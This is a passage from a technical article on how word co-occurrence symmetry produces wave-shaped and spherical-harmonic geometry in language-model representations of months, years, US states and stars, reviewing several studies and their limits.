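Suppose the vocabulary consists of winter, spring, summer and autumn, and that the entries of M are 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. The row for winter is then (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5) and the row for spring is (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). Multiplying M by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1 for winter, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for spring, −1 for summer and 0 for autumn. This is the same list, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. So is (0, 1, 0, −1). The list (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 2, but it gives every season the same value, so subtracting the average vector removes it. The fourth eigenvector,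 (1, −1, 1, −1), has eigenvalue 0. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1 therefore give the coordinates, which are, up to a common scale, (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn. The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, even though the entries of M depend only on how far apart two seasons are.

### Why a ring gives sines and cosines

The general assumption is that M_ij = C(distance between x_i and x_j), where x_i is the position of word i and C is the kernel. Take evenly spaced words on a ring and try the list cos(kx_j), with k chosen so that a whole number of waves fits around the ring. Multiplying it by row i of M gives

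Σ_j C(x_j − x_i) cos(kx_j) = Σ_a C(a) cos(kx_i + ka)
= cos(kx_i) · Σ_a C(a) cos(ka) − sin(kx_i) · Σ_a C(a) sin(ka).

The first step replaces each position x_j with its separation a from x_i, which works because every word on a ring has the same set of separations from the others. The last sum is zero because C is the same for a and −a while the sine changes sign. This leaves the original wave multiplied by λ_k = Σ_a C(a) cos(ka), so the wave is an eigenvector. The same calculation with a sine gives the same eigenvalue. Each frequency therefore contributes a sine and a cosine of equal size, which together make a circle.

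The text affects only the sizes of the waves, since the symmetry determines their form. Two corpora with different kernels would give circles of different radii, and perhaps rank them differently by size, but consecutive months would still be separated by equal angles on each circle. The argument also applies to a flat grid that wraps around at its edges, and Storan and colleagues extend it to other groups, including the rotations of a sphere.

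### How fast the harmonics fade

For months and years, Karkada and colleagues find that an exponential kernel, C(Δx) = exp(−Δx/σ), fits the counts well. They rescale positions to run from −1 to 1, so a trip round the calendar has length 2 and one month is 1/6. On the ring they also add the contributions from longer ways round, because a text that mentions April and January may mean the January before or the one after. With many evenly spaced words, the nth circle has the radius

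a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²)), with k_n = πn.

When σ = 0.5, the kernel falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, every three months. Then σ²k_n² is 2.47n², and the first four radii are 0.54, 0.30, 0.21 and 0.16. Each circle's share of the variance is proportional to its squared radius, so the first four circles account for 54%, 17%, 8% and 5%. For large n, the radius falls roughly as 1/n.

Even when σ is very large, the second circle is at least half as wide as the first, so no value of σ gives a plain circle. This explains why a three-dimensional plot of the months in language models looks like the edge of a Pringle, as several researchers had noticed. The months go around once in the first two components, while the third, which comes from the second circle, rises and falls twice.

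The measurements for months agree well with this prediction. In the Wikipedia counts, the exponential kernel fits everywhere except on the diagonal of M, which holds each month's co-occurrence with itself. An error on the diagonal adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it changes the ratios between the radii but not the waves or their ranking. In a much smaller sample of Wikipedia, Storan and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.96 between the first four components and the predicted waves, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month names. Karkada and colleagues also tested a ring of 365 dates, treating each phrase such as "January 1" as a single word, and the dates traced the predicted curves.

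They tested a language model, Gemma 2 2B, by giving it sentences such as "The month of the year is January" and recording the activation on the last token. The months again formed a loop in calendar order, and their Gram matrix was much like the one predicted from the text.

### Years on a line with two ends

Years do not wrap around. In a list that runs from 1700 to 2020, the year 1700 has neighbours on one side only, so the years no longer share one set of separations and the substitution above fails. Karkada and colleagues get round this with a special property of the exponential kernel. For a continuous line of positions, if averaging a function f with this kernel produces u, so that u(x) = ∫ exp(−|x − y|/σ) f(y) dy, then u − σ²u″ = 2σf. For an eigenvector, u is λφ and f is φ, which gives

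φ″ = −k²φ, with λ = 2σ / (1 + σ²k²).

This is the equation of a vibrating string, and its solutions are again sines and cosines. The ends of the line determine which frequencies can occur. For the sines, the condition is tan k = −σk. For the cosines, after subtracting the average, it is tan k = k / (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²). The frequencies are no longer whole numbers. The table gives the first three for σ = 0.5.

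| Wave | Ring: cycles | Ring: amplitude a | Line: cycles from end to end | Line: amplitude a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Second | 2 | 0.30 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| Third | 3 | 0.21 | 1.62 | 0.37 |

On the ring, each wave fills two components, a sine and a cosine, while on the line, sines and cosines alternate and each fills only one. A plot of the line's first two components therefore shows an open horseshoe instead of a circle, and later components add ripples to it.

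Statisticians knew this shape long before language models. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured the distance between two members by how often they voted differently, then transformed the distances so that only small ones counted much. The main components showed two horseshoes, one for each party, with members arranged roughly by ideology within each. For evenly spaced points on a line, Diaconis and colleagues proved that the first two components are close to sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)), with x running from 0 to 1. Karkada and colleagues' conditions give the same two frequencies for σ = 2.

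The embeddings for the years from 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, with local deviations that leave the overall loop intact. The curves have kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that they co-occur with their neighbours differently from other years, which breaks the symmetry slightly. Gemma 2 2B processes a year digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations, and its Gram matrix has bright stripes at separations of a century.

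### The 48 contiguous states

Places are the hardest case for the theory and the most important one for this subject. Cities and states are unevenly spaced, so there is no formula for the eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues instead calculated them numerically for the 48 contiguous US states. They gave each state the latitude and longitude of its centre and set

d = √(Δlat² + 0.78·Δlon²), M = 10·exp(−d/20).

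The factor 0.78 allows for a degree of longitude being shorter than a degree of latitude in the United States. The formula should square this factor but doesn't, which makes east-west distances about 13% too long. They chose the 10 and the 20 by eye and report that other values give similar patterns.

The leading components that result vary slowly across the map and later ones vary faster, though they are not exact waves. Karkada and colleagues found similar patterns in Wikipedia word embeddings, in sentence vectors from the text embedding model EmbeddingGemma, and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma they left out the first component, which mainly separated states with two tokens in their names, such as West Virginia and North Dakota, from the rest. Word embeddings with fewer dimensions matched the map better than larger ones. Distance also left a good deal of every model's Gram matrix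 unexplained.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for months. The researchers compared coloured maps without computing a score, and they guessed how the kernel depends on distance, whereas for months and years they fitted it to counts. Almost any spatial data would also vary slowly across a map. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) discuss the same problem in genetics in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*. Neighbouring populations tend to share gene variants, and this alone produces periodic shapes in maps of principal components, which can be mistaken for traces of particular migrations. If the vectors for the states mostly reflected regions, such as the South or New England, they too would vary slowly across the map, because a region's states are next to each other.

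The flat case also has edges, which distort the embedding. Karkada and colleagues calculated that the middle of a square grid keeps its shape, but the borders bend, much as the ends of a timeline do.

### Reading a coordinate from waves

To find a position from waves, a linear probe has to build a straight line out of sines. On a ring cut open at one point, with x running from −1 to 1, Fourier's formula is

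x = (2/π)·(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

The variance of x is 1/3 and the variance of the nth term is 2/(π²n²), so the nth sine accounts for a share 6/(π²n²) of the variance of x. The first N sines together account for (6/π²)·Σ1/n², which is 61% for one sine, 83% for three and 94% for ten.

With the exponential kernel, the weights are also easy to find. The terms of Fourier's formula and the radii of the circles both shrink roughly as 1/n, so their ratio hardly changes. For σ = 0.5, the best weights are 1.19, −1.05, 1.02 and −1.01. A probe only needs to alternate between adding and subtracting the sines, and a penalty on large weights does not stop it from using the higher harmonics.

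A probe needs many more components to read positions on a map than on a timeline. Only waves that run exactly east-west help it read longitude from a regular grid, but the leading components also include north-south and diagonal waves. Karkada and colleagues prove that with r components the error falls at least as fast as 1/r on a ring and 1/√r on a plane that wraps around. By their bounds, 14 components are enough to bring the unexplained variance below 10% on a ring, and about 145 are enough on a plane.

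They checked the prediction for a timeline with word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they fitted a probe to 60 randomly chosen years, using only the first r components, and tested it on 60 others. The error on the fitted years fell at about the predicted rate as r rose. When r reached 60, the probe had as many weights as examples, and its error on the other years rose sharply. A penalty on the weights removed this spike.

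Position is even easier to recover on an open line. If σ is very large, the slowest wave is close to the half-cycle from the first section, sin(πx/2), whose R² for position is 0.986. For σ = 0.5, the slowest wave turns back before it reaches the ends, which lowers its R² to 0.92. Including the third component, the next sine, raises it to 0.98. A perfect coordinate code would score 1. Gurnee and Tegmark's best linear probe scored 0.911, so the difference between the wave code and a coordinate code is far smaller than the error from other sources, and R² cannot distinguish them.

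### Measurements that can tell the codes apart

The components that a probe doesn't need are the most informative. In a coordinate code for years, the centred vectors lie along one straight line, so one component represents time and any others are noise or relate to other properties. A wave code has a series of further components, whose frequencies and relative sizes depend on the single number σ. Karkada and colleagues estimate σ from the text rather than from the vectors, so they have little freedom to adjust the prediction afterwards. In their word embeddings for years, both the frequencies and the relative sizes roughly match the prediction.

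Plotting two components against each other shows the same thing. In a wave code, the points trace a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. Plotting the first component against the second gives the horseshoe, and higher pairs give curves with more loops. A pure coordinate code for time has no second component to plot.

The Gram matrix offers another test, because only the wave code gives equally separated pairs equal inner products. In such a code, the inner product of 1750 and 1760 should be about the same as that of 1950 and 1960. Testing years this way requires the original vectors, because subtracting the average disrupts the pattern on an open line, though not on a ring.

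Passing these tests would rule out a plain coordinate code but would not show that a model contains anything like a set of oscillators. In Diaconis and colleagues' model of votes in Congress, for example, each bill has a cut-point on a left-right line, and members on opposite sides of it vote differently, so the raw record of a bill is a step. Waves appear only in the principal components, because the chance that two members disagree depends on the distance between them. A language model might have many overlapping patches, each active for one stretch of history or one part of the map. If the overlap between two positions depended only on their separation, the principal components would again be sines and cosines. The mesh of reference points that Gurnee and Tegmark propose could pass all three tests in this way, if the points were evenly spaced and broad enough. The tests show that the Gram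 matrix is symmetric under shifts, but many different sets of vectors can have the same Gram matrix.

### Months without month–month co-occurrences

The circle of months does not seem to come directly from how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of M to 0, the value for words that appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the full vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the original values of the deleted entries.

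Their abstract describes the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but their procedure edits the table of co-occurrence counts instead. A sentence about a festival that runs from June to July still adds to the counts for "June" with "festival" and "July" with "festival". Removing the sentences would be a somewhat stricter test.

With enough dimensions, the embedding would reproduce the edited table exactly, including the zeros, and the circle would disappear. But with 1,000 dimensions, it can keep only patterns that many words share, such as the time of year. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Many other words are seasonal too, so the embedding can place the months using these words, even if the months never appear together.

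Karkada and colleagues tested this explanation on small tables. With just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, and still no information about pairs of months, the months came out in the right order. They did not when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. With 100 seasonal words, the reconstruction was very good. The researchers found these words by measuring how closely each word's vector follows the cycle of the months, so the selection already draws on the calendar. The test on the full vocabulary is more convincing because it involves no such selection.

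They also give a mathematical model of the effect. Let t be the time of year, which the text need not mention, and suppose that word i has its own peak season t_i. At time t its probability is

P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is a curve that is highest at 0 and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently of each other once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

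P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)·(1 + K(t_i − t_j)),

where K(Δ) is the average over the year of g(u)·g(u + Δ). The co-occurrence of two words then depends only on the time between their peaks. For example, let g be a cosine with height 0.8, so that a word is 1.8 times as common as usual at its peak and 0.2 times as common half a year later. Then K is a cosine with height 0.32. January and February meet 1.28 times as often as chance predicts, while January and July meet 0.68 times as often. These figures follow even though no sentence in the model links one month to another.

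This also explains why the deletion does so little damage. The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the months' entries changes only 144 of the table's 625 million numbers, none by more than 2. With enough seasonal words, this can hardly turn the leading eigenvectors. However, the model itself assumes some symmetry, because every word has the same seasonal curve, only shifted, and the peaks are spread evenly over the year. Real seasonal words probably bunch around holidays such as Christmas.

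The idea comes from work on word analogies. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) models each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female. In this model, the main eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table each encode one attribute, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Other researchers had found that such analogies remain even after every sentence containing both words of a pair is removed. Karkada and colleagues combine this model with the translation-symmetry model and show that seasons and yes-or-no attributes end up in perpendicular parts of the space. Co-occurrence can therefore produce straight directions for yes-or-no attributes and waves for quantities that vary continuously. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same approach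 to concepts that form a hierarchy.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, ran a related deletion test on transformers with 300 million parameters. They studied the vectors for the numbers from 0 to 999, which contain strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. In one version of the training text, no sequence contained more than one number. A linear classifier could still tell a number's last digit from its vector, but its score fell from 85 to 45, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. So the other words in the text account for a good part of the structure, as they do for the months, but numbers appearing together add a lot.

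In another version, Fu and colleagues replaced each number with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is. The classifier fell to chance, but the waves were as strong as before, so they evidently came only from how often each number occurs. An LSTM, an older kind of language model, had a stronger wave with period 10 than the transformer did, yet the classifier could extract no information from it. A peak in the spectrum is therefore poor evidence of an orderly code. Karkada and colleagues use a more demanding test, comparing several predicted frequencies and amplitudes, although Fu and colleagues leave open whether months and weekdays have a similar problem.

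### From word embeddings to language models

All of the theorems concern static word embeddings, and they are not exact even there. The simplest version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the table from Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive. Karkada and colleagues give a second version that allows for this. Their fitted curves predict the frequencies and relative sizes of the components well, but still get the absolute sizes wrong in most cases.

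Language models differ from these embeddings mainly in their use of context. The word "may" is usually a verb, which pulls its static vector away from the other months, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the principal components. When they gave Gemma 2 2B only the names of the months, May stayed out of place through all the layers, but when they put the names in a sentence about months, it moved towards its place on the circle from layer to layer. A fixed table of co-occurrences cannot account for this movement because it has only one row for "may", whatever the context.

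*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) tested how well such a table can predict a model's average representations. Adler and colleagues ran a corpus through language models and recorded the average attention from each kind of token to each other kind. Starting from the input vectors, they applied these averages and the model's own feed-forward parts layer by layer. The result closely followed the average vector of each token in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. The predictions were worse when they replaced average attention with co-occurrence. But the two are strongly correlated, and Adler and colleagues suggest that this is why co-occurrence seems to shape real models so much.

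They also found that its influence changes during training. Early on, they could replace all of a model's attention with the averages without making its predictions any worse. The replacement began to hurt predictions at about the time the model started repeating patterns from earlier in the same text, and the harm grew from then on. Co-occurrence may therefore produce the circles and ripples early, with later training adjusting them to the context. The early geometry may matter most for a place name on its own, but it could be a poor guide to how the model represents "Paris" in a paragraph about Paris, Texas.

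For geography, the main uncertainty is whether co-occurrence depends only on distance. Paris is about 260 kilometres from Brussels and 660 from Marseille, so if co-occurrence depended only on distance and fell with it, Paris would appear more often with Brussels than with Marseille, relative to chance. But Paris and Marseille are in the same country, which could easily reverse that. The 48 US states can't be used to test this effect because they are all in one country.

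## Rotational symmetry and the night-sky sphere

The night sky is in some ways a simpler test of the symmetry argument than a map of Europe, because trade, war and shared language don't bring the names of distant stars together in text. Constellations do, however, divide the sky into regions, as borders divide a continent. Positions in the sky also lie on a sphere, whose symmetries are rotations, while the proof for months and years covers only shifts. Storan and colleagues prove a version of the result for every finite group and for a large class of continuous groups.

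### What takes the place of sines and cosines

The main idea fits in one line of algebra. Suppose that φ is an eigenvector of the co-occurrence table M with eigenvalue λ, and that a transformation g leaves M unchanged. Now move the whole pattern with g, so that each word i gets the value that φ had at g⁻¹i, the word that g carries to i. Multiplying the moved pattern by M gives

Σ_j M(i, j) φ(g⁻¹j) = Σ_k M(i, gk) φ(k) = Σ_k M(g⁻¹i, k) φ(k) = λ φ(g⁻¹i).

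The first step substitutes j = gk, and the second uses the symmetry of the text. The moved pattern is therefore also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. For example, a cosine wave over the months that peaks in January has the same eigenvalue as one that peaks in February. All twelve shifted versions are mixtures of one cosine and one sine.

Each eigenvalue thus belongs to a family of patterns that the group mixes only with one another. Mathematicians describe this mixing with group representations, which are not the same thing as the representations inside a model. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every member g so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices, ρ(g)ρ(h) = ρ(gh). It is irreducible if there is no smaller subspace that all the matrices carry into itself. For the turns of a circle, there is one irreducible representation for each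 frequency k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It assigns to a turn by θ the 2×2 matrix that rotates the plane by kθ. No line through the origin stays in place under every turn, so this plane does not split any further. (With complex numbers it would, but embeddings are real.)

Storan and colleagues prove that if, for any two words, exactly one member of a finite group carries the first to the second, then the components of the embeddings are entries of these matrices, apart from scale and a rotation of the axes. For the months, a column of the matrix is (cos kθ, sin kθ), which is the wave code again.

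The theorem also covers groups in which the order of operations matters. Storan and colleagues studied the 24 major and minor triads in 371 Bach chorales. A triad can be transposed or mirrored (turning major into minor), and the result depends on which comes first. Co-occurrence was close to symmetric under this group, with an R² of 0.822. The chords formed the predicted pair of interleaved circles, ordered by the circle of fifths, and their average cosine similarity to the prediction was 0.98.

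### The sphere theorem

A point on a sphere of radius 1 has three coordinates, x, y and z, with x² + y² + z² = 1. Rotating the sphere turns each coordinate into a mixture of all three, so x, y and z form a family of three patterns. The next family comes from products of two coordinates. There are six of these (x², y², z², xy, yz and zx), but the three squares add up to 1, which leaves five independent patterns that vary over the sphere: xy, yz, zx, x² − y² and 3z² − 1. Rotations mix these five only with one another. Products of three coordinates add a family of seven.

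These patterns are the spherical harmonics, and the number of coordinates in the product is the degree, ℓ. There are 2ℓ + 1 independent harmonics of degree ℓ, and together they span an irreducible representation of the rotations. Harmonics of higher degree vary faster across the sphere. For example, z (degree 1) is positive over one hemisphere and negative over the other, while 3z² − 1 (degree 2) is positive around both poles and negative in a band around the equator.

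Suppose that the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them, so that M = C(t), where t is the cosine of that angle. The theorem then gives the object at point p the components

√c_ℓ · Y_ℓm(p), with c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt,

where t runs from −1 to 1. Here Y_ℓm is the harmonic of degree ℓ with index m, and m takes 2ℓ + 1 values. P_ℓ is the Legendre polynomial of degree ℓ, of which the first three are t, (3t² − 1)/2 and (5t³ − 3t)/2. All the components of one degree have the same weight, so the text supplies a single number per degree. Degree 0 is the same for every object, and subtracting the average removes it.

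If C(t) = t, only c₁ is nonzero, and the embedding is a round sphere in three dimensions. Other kernels add further degrees. With C(t) = ((1 + t)/2)², which falls to half its peak at a separation of 66°, degree 1 has 75% of the variance after centring and degree 2 has 25%. With the narrower kernel ((1 + t)/2)⁸, which falls to half its peak at about 33°, degrees 1, 2 and 3 have 30%, 32% and 22%. So if writers mostly mention close neighbours together, their text should produce a surface that bends through many dimensions.

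The proof assumes there is a word at every point on the sphere. A rotation rarely moves one named star exactly onto another, so for a real list of objects the harmonics are an approximation. The approximation is better if the objects cover the sky evenly.

### A map of the sky in seven models

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for such a map in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is" and "stargazers spot X right beside", none of which mentions coordinates. At every layer, they recorded the activation on the last token and computed the principal components of the 4,700 activations. They then predicted each object's x,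 y and z coordinates from the first few components, using a linear formula fitted to the other objects.

In six of the seven models, R² at the best layer was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the median error was between 12 and 21 degrees. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the map puts most objects in or near the right constellation. The map is faint and spread over many components in early layers, but is concentrated in the first eight in later layers. In Mistral Large 2, it mostly occupies components 2 to 4, while the first component separates stars from constellations. The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, had a much weaker map.

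Leaving out one object at a time is a fairly lenient test. The probe that places Betelgeuse was trained on Orion and Rigel, so it could do well even if the model only linked each star to its constellation. Such links can't explain the whole result, because many constellations, such as Lynx, contain none of the 85 stars. Leaving out each constellation together with its stars would show how much they explain.

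### The test against a flat chart

Astronomers give positions as right ascension, the sky's longitude, and declination, its latitude. A model might therefore store a flat chart of these two numbers, and the probe might recover sphere coordinates only because they correlate with the chart's. Declination does not help distinguish the two representations, since the corresponding sphere coordinate is its sine, and a straight-line fit from one to the other has an R² of 0.99 on an evenly covered sphere. Right ascension is more useful. It jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, so the best linear formula for it from x, y and z has an R² of only 0.56.

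Berdnikov and Liokumovich used this difference. They averaged each object's vectors over the prompts and computed the squared distance between every pair of objects in the first eight components. They fitted these distances as a weighted sum of the squared differences in x, y, z, right ascension and declination. If a model held two codes in perpendicular directions, the squared distances would add in this way, by Pythagoras' theorem. They left out constellations that straddle the jump, and counted declination and its sine as one term because the two could not be separated.

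The weight on right ascension was zero or negative, while the weights on the two sphere coordinates that depend on it remained clearly positive. This is good evidence that the leading components contain no straight axis for right ascension, although later components might contain a flat chart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also found no consistent link between how far out an object lies in the model's map and its true distance from Earth, so the map is apparently not a three-dimensional model of space either. However, constellations did lie somewhat further out than stars.

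The test compares one kind of map with another and was not designed to detect higher harmonics. The coordinates x, y and z are the spherical harmonics of degree 1, so both a plain globe, which uses only these coordinates, and a full series of harmonics would pass.

### How the map depends on the prompt

The sphere almost disappears when the prompt is not about position. With prompts such as "the discovery of X is due to" and "X is composed mainly of", R² in the first eight components was close to zero. In the first 32 it was low, and it fell further in later layers. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had started with more varied prompts and kept the kinds that worked better, which were about an object's immediate surroundings and specified the night sky. This choice probably raised the scores a little, but it seems unlikely to explain an R² of 0.85 on objects that the probe had not seen.

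The dependence on prompts matters more for interpreting the sphere. Llama-2 gave nearly the same latitudes and longitudes with or without a prompt for them, but the sky map seems to form mainly when the task requires it. The prompts about neighbouring stars also end where the model must name one. "Betelgeuse" and "Rigel" have similar continuations, while "Betelgeuse" and "Antares" have very different ones. The activations of two neighbouring stars might therefore be similar just because the model is about to produce similar words. This could make inner products fall with angular separation without any stored map. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open whether the directions of the sphere correspond to particular output words.

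### Looking for the higher harmonics

Berdnikov and Liokumovich also asked whether co-occurrence could explain their sphere. Storan and colleagues tried to answer this with the pair's released activations, which contain the first 16 principal components at each layer. They averaged over the prompts, chose the layer for each model where a linear formula best predicted the positions, and computed the Gram matrix of the 188 vectors.

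If the vectors are symmetric under rotations, each entry of this matrix should depend only on the angle between the two objects. Storan and colleagues tested this as they had for the months, but averaged over 10-degree bins. In Mistral Large 2, the averages explained 49% of the variation, compared with 0.2% with the objects' positions shuffled. The table gives this share for all seven models, along with the probe's R² for x, y and z. Storan and colleagues scored the probe on the same objects they fitted it to, so its R² is higher than in the leave-one-out test.

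| Model | Share of Gram matrix explained by separation | R² for x, y and z | Components in order of degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.581 | 0.928 | yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.490 | 0.905 | yes |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.484 | 0.904 | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.440 | 0.865 | mostly |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.395 | 0.898 | mostly |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.238 | 0.836 | borderline |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.072 | 0.634 | no |

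A linear formula recovers positions from Mixtral's vectors nearly as well as from Qwen3-32B's, but the angle between two objects explains only about half as much of Mixtral's Gram matrix as it does of Qwen3-32B's. For gpt-oss-120b, the formula still scores 0.634, even though the model's vectors have almost no rotational symmetry.

Storan and colleagues then measured how much of each component consists of harmonics of each degree. In Mistral Large 2, components 1 to 4 are mainly degree 1, components 5 to 8 are mainly degree 2, and degree 3 follows. The theory predicts blocks of three, five and seven components. The researchers attribute the extra component in the first block to the direction that separates stars from constellations, which makes up most of component 1. Five of the seven models have the same general order.

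For a more direct comparison, they searched the first four components of Mistral Large 2 for the three-dimensional subspace closest to the degree-1 prediction, then rotated and scaled the prediction to fit. The average cosine similarity between an object's predicted and actual vectors was 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled positions. This adds little to the earlier finding that a linear formula recovers x, y and z from the leading components. The degree-2 result is more informative, because a plain globe would have nothing in components 5 to 12. The best five-dimensional subspace of those components matched the prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.17 after shuffling.

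Storan and colleagues conclude that the representation is a set of spherical harmonics rather than a sphere. It is still a sphere in a looser sense, because neighbouring objects remain neighbours on a closed surface. But the surface bends through further dimensions, just as the second harmonic bends the circle of months into the shape of a Pringle's edge.

### Star guides and Wikipedia

None of this yet involves text. For the language models, Storan and colleagues replace the theorem's co-occurrence table with the Gram matrix of the activations. By the same algebra, a Gram matrix that depends only on angle has harmonic components, whatever the cause of that dependence. The results for the seven models therefore concern the symmetry of the vectors, and connecting it to the symmetry of the text requires a separate measurement.

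Storan and colleagues made that measurement on old astronomy books. They took 24 from Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright books, and counted two objects as co-occurring when their names appeared within 30 words of each other. Four books, all guides that lead the reader from one object to the next across the sky, passed their test for inclusion: *A Field Book of the Stars*, *Round the Year with the Stars*, *Astronomy with an Opera-Glass* and *Astronomy for Young Australians*. Together, these four have 131,000 tokens and mention 39 objects often enough to count.

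The first three components of the books' co-occurrence table matched the degree-1 harmonics with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. For degree 2, the similarity was 0.39, compared with 0.27 for the shuffles, 5% of which scored 0.35 or more. The kernel had nearly the same shape as Mistral Large 2's, with a correlation of 0.95.

The selection of books weakens the evidence for degree 1. A book passed if its co-occurrence table correlated with the cosine of the angle between objects, at a significance level of 0.05. That cosine is the inner product of the objects' x, y and z coordinates, which is exactly what the degree-1 harmonics predict. Finding degree 1 in the selected books is therefore partly circular, and the comparison with shuffled positions does not correct for this. The selection still provides some evidence, since only about one book in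 24 should pass by chance, and all four that passed had p-values of 0.01 or less. Degree 2 is the more independent test because it played no direct part in the selection, and the books only just beat chance on it.

Storan and colleagues attribute the weakness to the small amount of text. They took the books' kernel as the truth, simulated co-occurrence counts from it, and found that the match of 0.55 was better than that of about 93% of simulated samples of the same size. The simulated match rose to the level of Mistral Large 2 with 32 to 64 times as much text, or 4 to 8 million tokens of star guides, which could easily have been in a large model's training data. The calculation shows that the explanation is possible, but nobody has measured how much such text the models were trained on or whether its kernel is the same as the books'.

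Ordinary text does not show the pattern. In a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia, the correlation between co-occurrence and the cosine of the angle was 0.01. Many star names, such as Peacock and Mimosa, have more common meanings, and Algol is also a programming language. Unlike a table of counts, a language model can use context to tell the star from the bird, which may be why the prompts have to mention the sky. The sphere would therefore have to come from a small, specialised part of the training text. Another possible source is catalogues and encyclopedia entries that list right ascension and declination, and the models that reason before answering can state most stars' coordinates to within a degree.

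### What the reanalysis leaves open

The objects do not cover the sky evenly, so Storan and colleagues gave less weight to those in crowded regions, measuring crowding over roughly 20 degrees. The weights affect the averages, the centring and the eigenvectors, so the components are not quite the ordinary principal components of the activations. Storan and colleagues describe the unevenness as slight and expect acceptable results without the weights. Repeating the analysis unweighted would show whether the blocks depend on the weighting.

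The released data also limit how far anyone can follow the series, because they have only 16 dimensions and the harmonics of degrees 1 to 3 already fill 15. Choosing the layer where positions are easiest to read also favours degree 1.

Shuffling the positions rules out chance but not other causes of similarity between neighbours. Stars in the same constellation share myths and names, and stars at similar right ascensions are visible in the same season, so descriptions of them share many words. If this overlap decreases steadily as the angle between stars grows, it will produce harmonics too. This is consistent with the co-occurrence view, since shared words also explain why the months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted the month–month entries. But it counts against treating the harmonics as evidence that a model computes with waves.

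### The missing test on Earth

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind for places on Earth. Karkada and colleagues and Gurnee and Tegmark both worked with flat maps. Park tried spherical coordinates in early experiments but switched to a flat plane, reasoning that a model has to build its own geometry whatever the shape of the world. Feuerstein and colleagues plan to replace their straight longitude axis with a circular one. The closest work is *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024), which fitted a probe for x, y and z to landmarks, but this probe reads only degree 1.

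A convincing test would first have to establish that relative co-occurrence in the text depends on great-circle distance in the same way everywhere, including within Africa and Europe and across the Atlantic and the date line. Pairs of cities in the same country would also need roughly the same relative co-occurrence as equally distant pairs separated by a border. The kernel computed from the text should then predict the relative sizes of the harmonic blocks in the model, without being adjusted to fit the activations.

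Uneven coverage is a much bigger problem on Earth than in the sky. Most of the surface is ocean, and weighting the cities differently can't fill gaps as large as the Pacific. Harmonics that are perpendicular over the whole sphere overlap when sampled only on land, so clean blocks of three, five and seven would be unlikely even if the theory were right. Researchers would have to calculate the eigenvectors numerically from the kernel at the cities' actual positions, as Karkada and colleagues did for the states.

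They would also have to go well beyond degree 3. At that degree, the distance from a wave's crest to its trough is about 6,700 kilometres, so labels for continents or regional habits of writing could produce much the same pattern. *World Properties without World Models* finds that in static embeddings, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "centred" and those of western places are closer to the names of American universities. At degree 20, the distance from crest to trough is 1,000 kilometres, about the width of France, and the harmonics up to that degree fill 440 components. The predictions of a distance kernel would differ clearly from those of a list of countries only at about that scale.

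## The view that the maps reflect word associations

Articles about French towns contain words such as "French", "commune" and "Paris", while articles about Thai towns contain a different set. A model that learns from text will give French towns similar vectors, so a probe fitted to some of them will place the others nearby. On this view, a decoded map shows little more than that the model has learned which words appear together. The geometry comes from the latitudes and longitudes that the researcher used to fit the probe.

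### Maps from newspapers and word vectors

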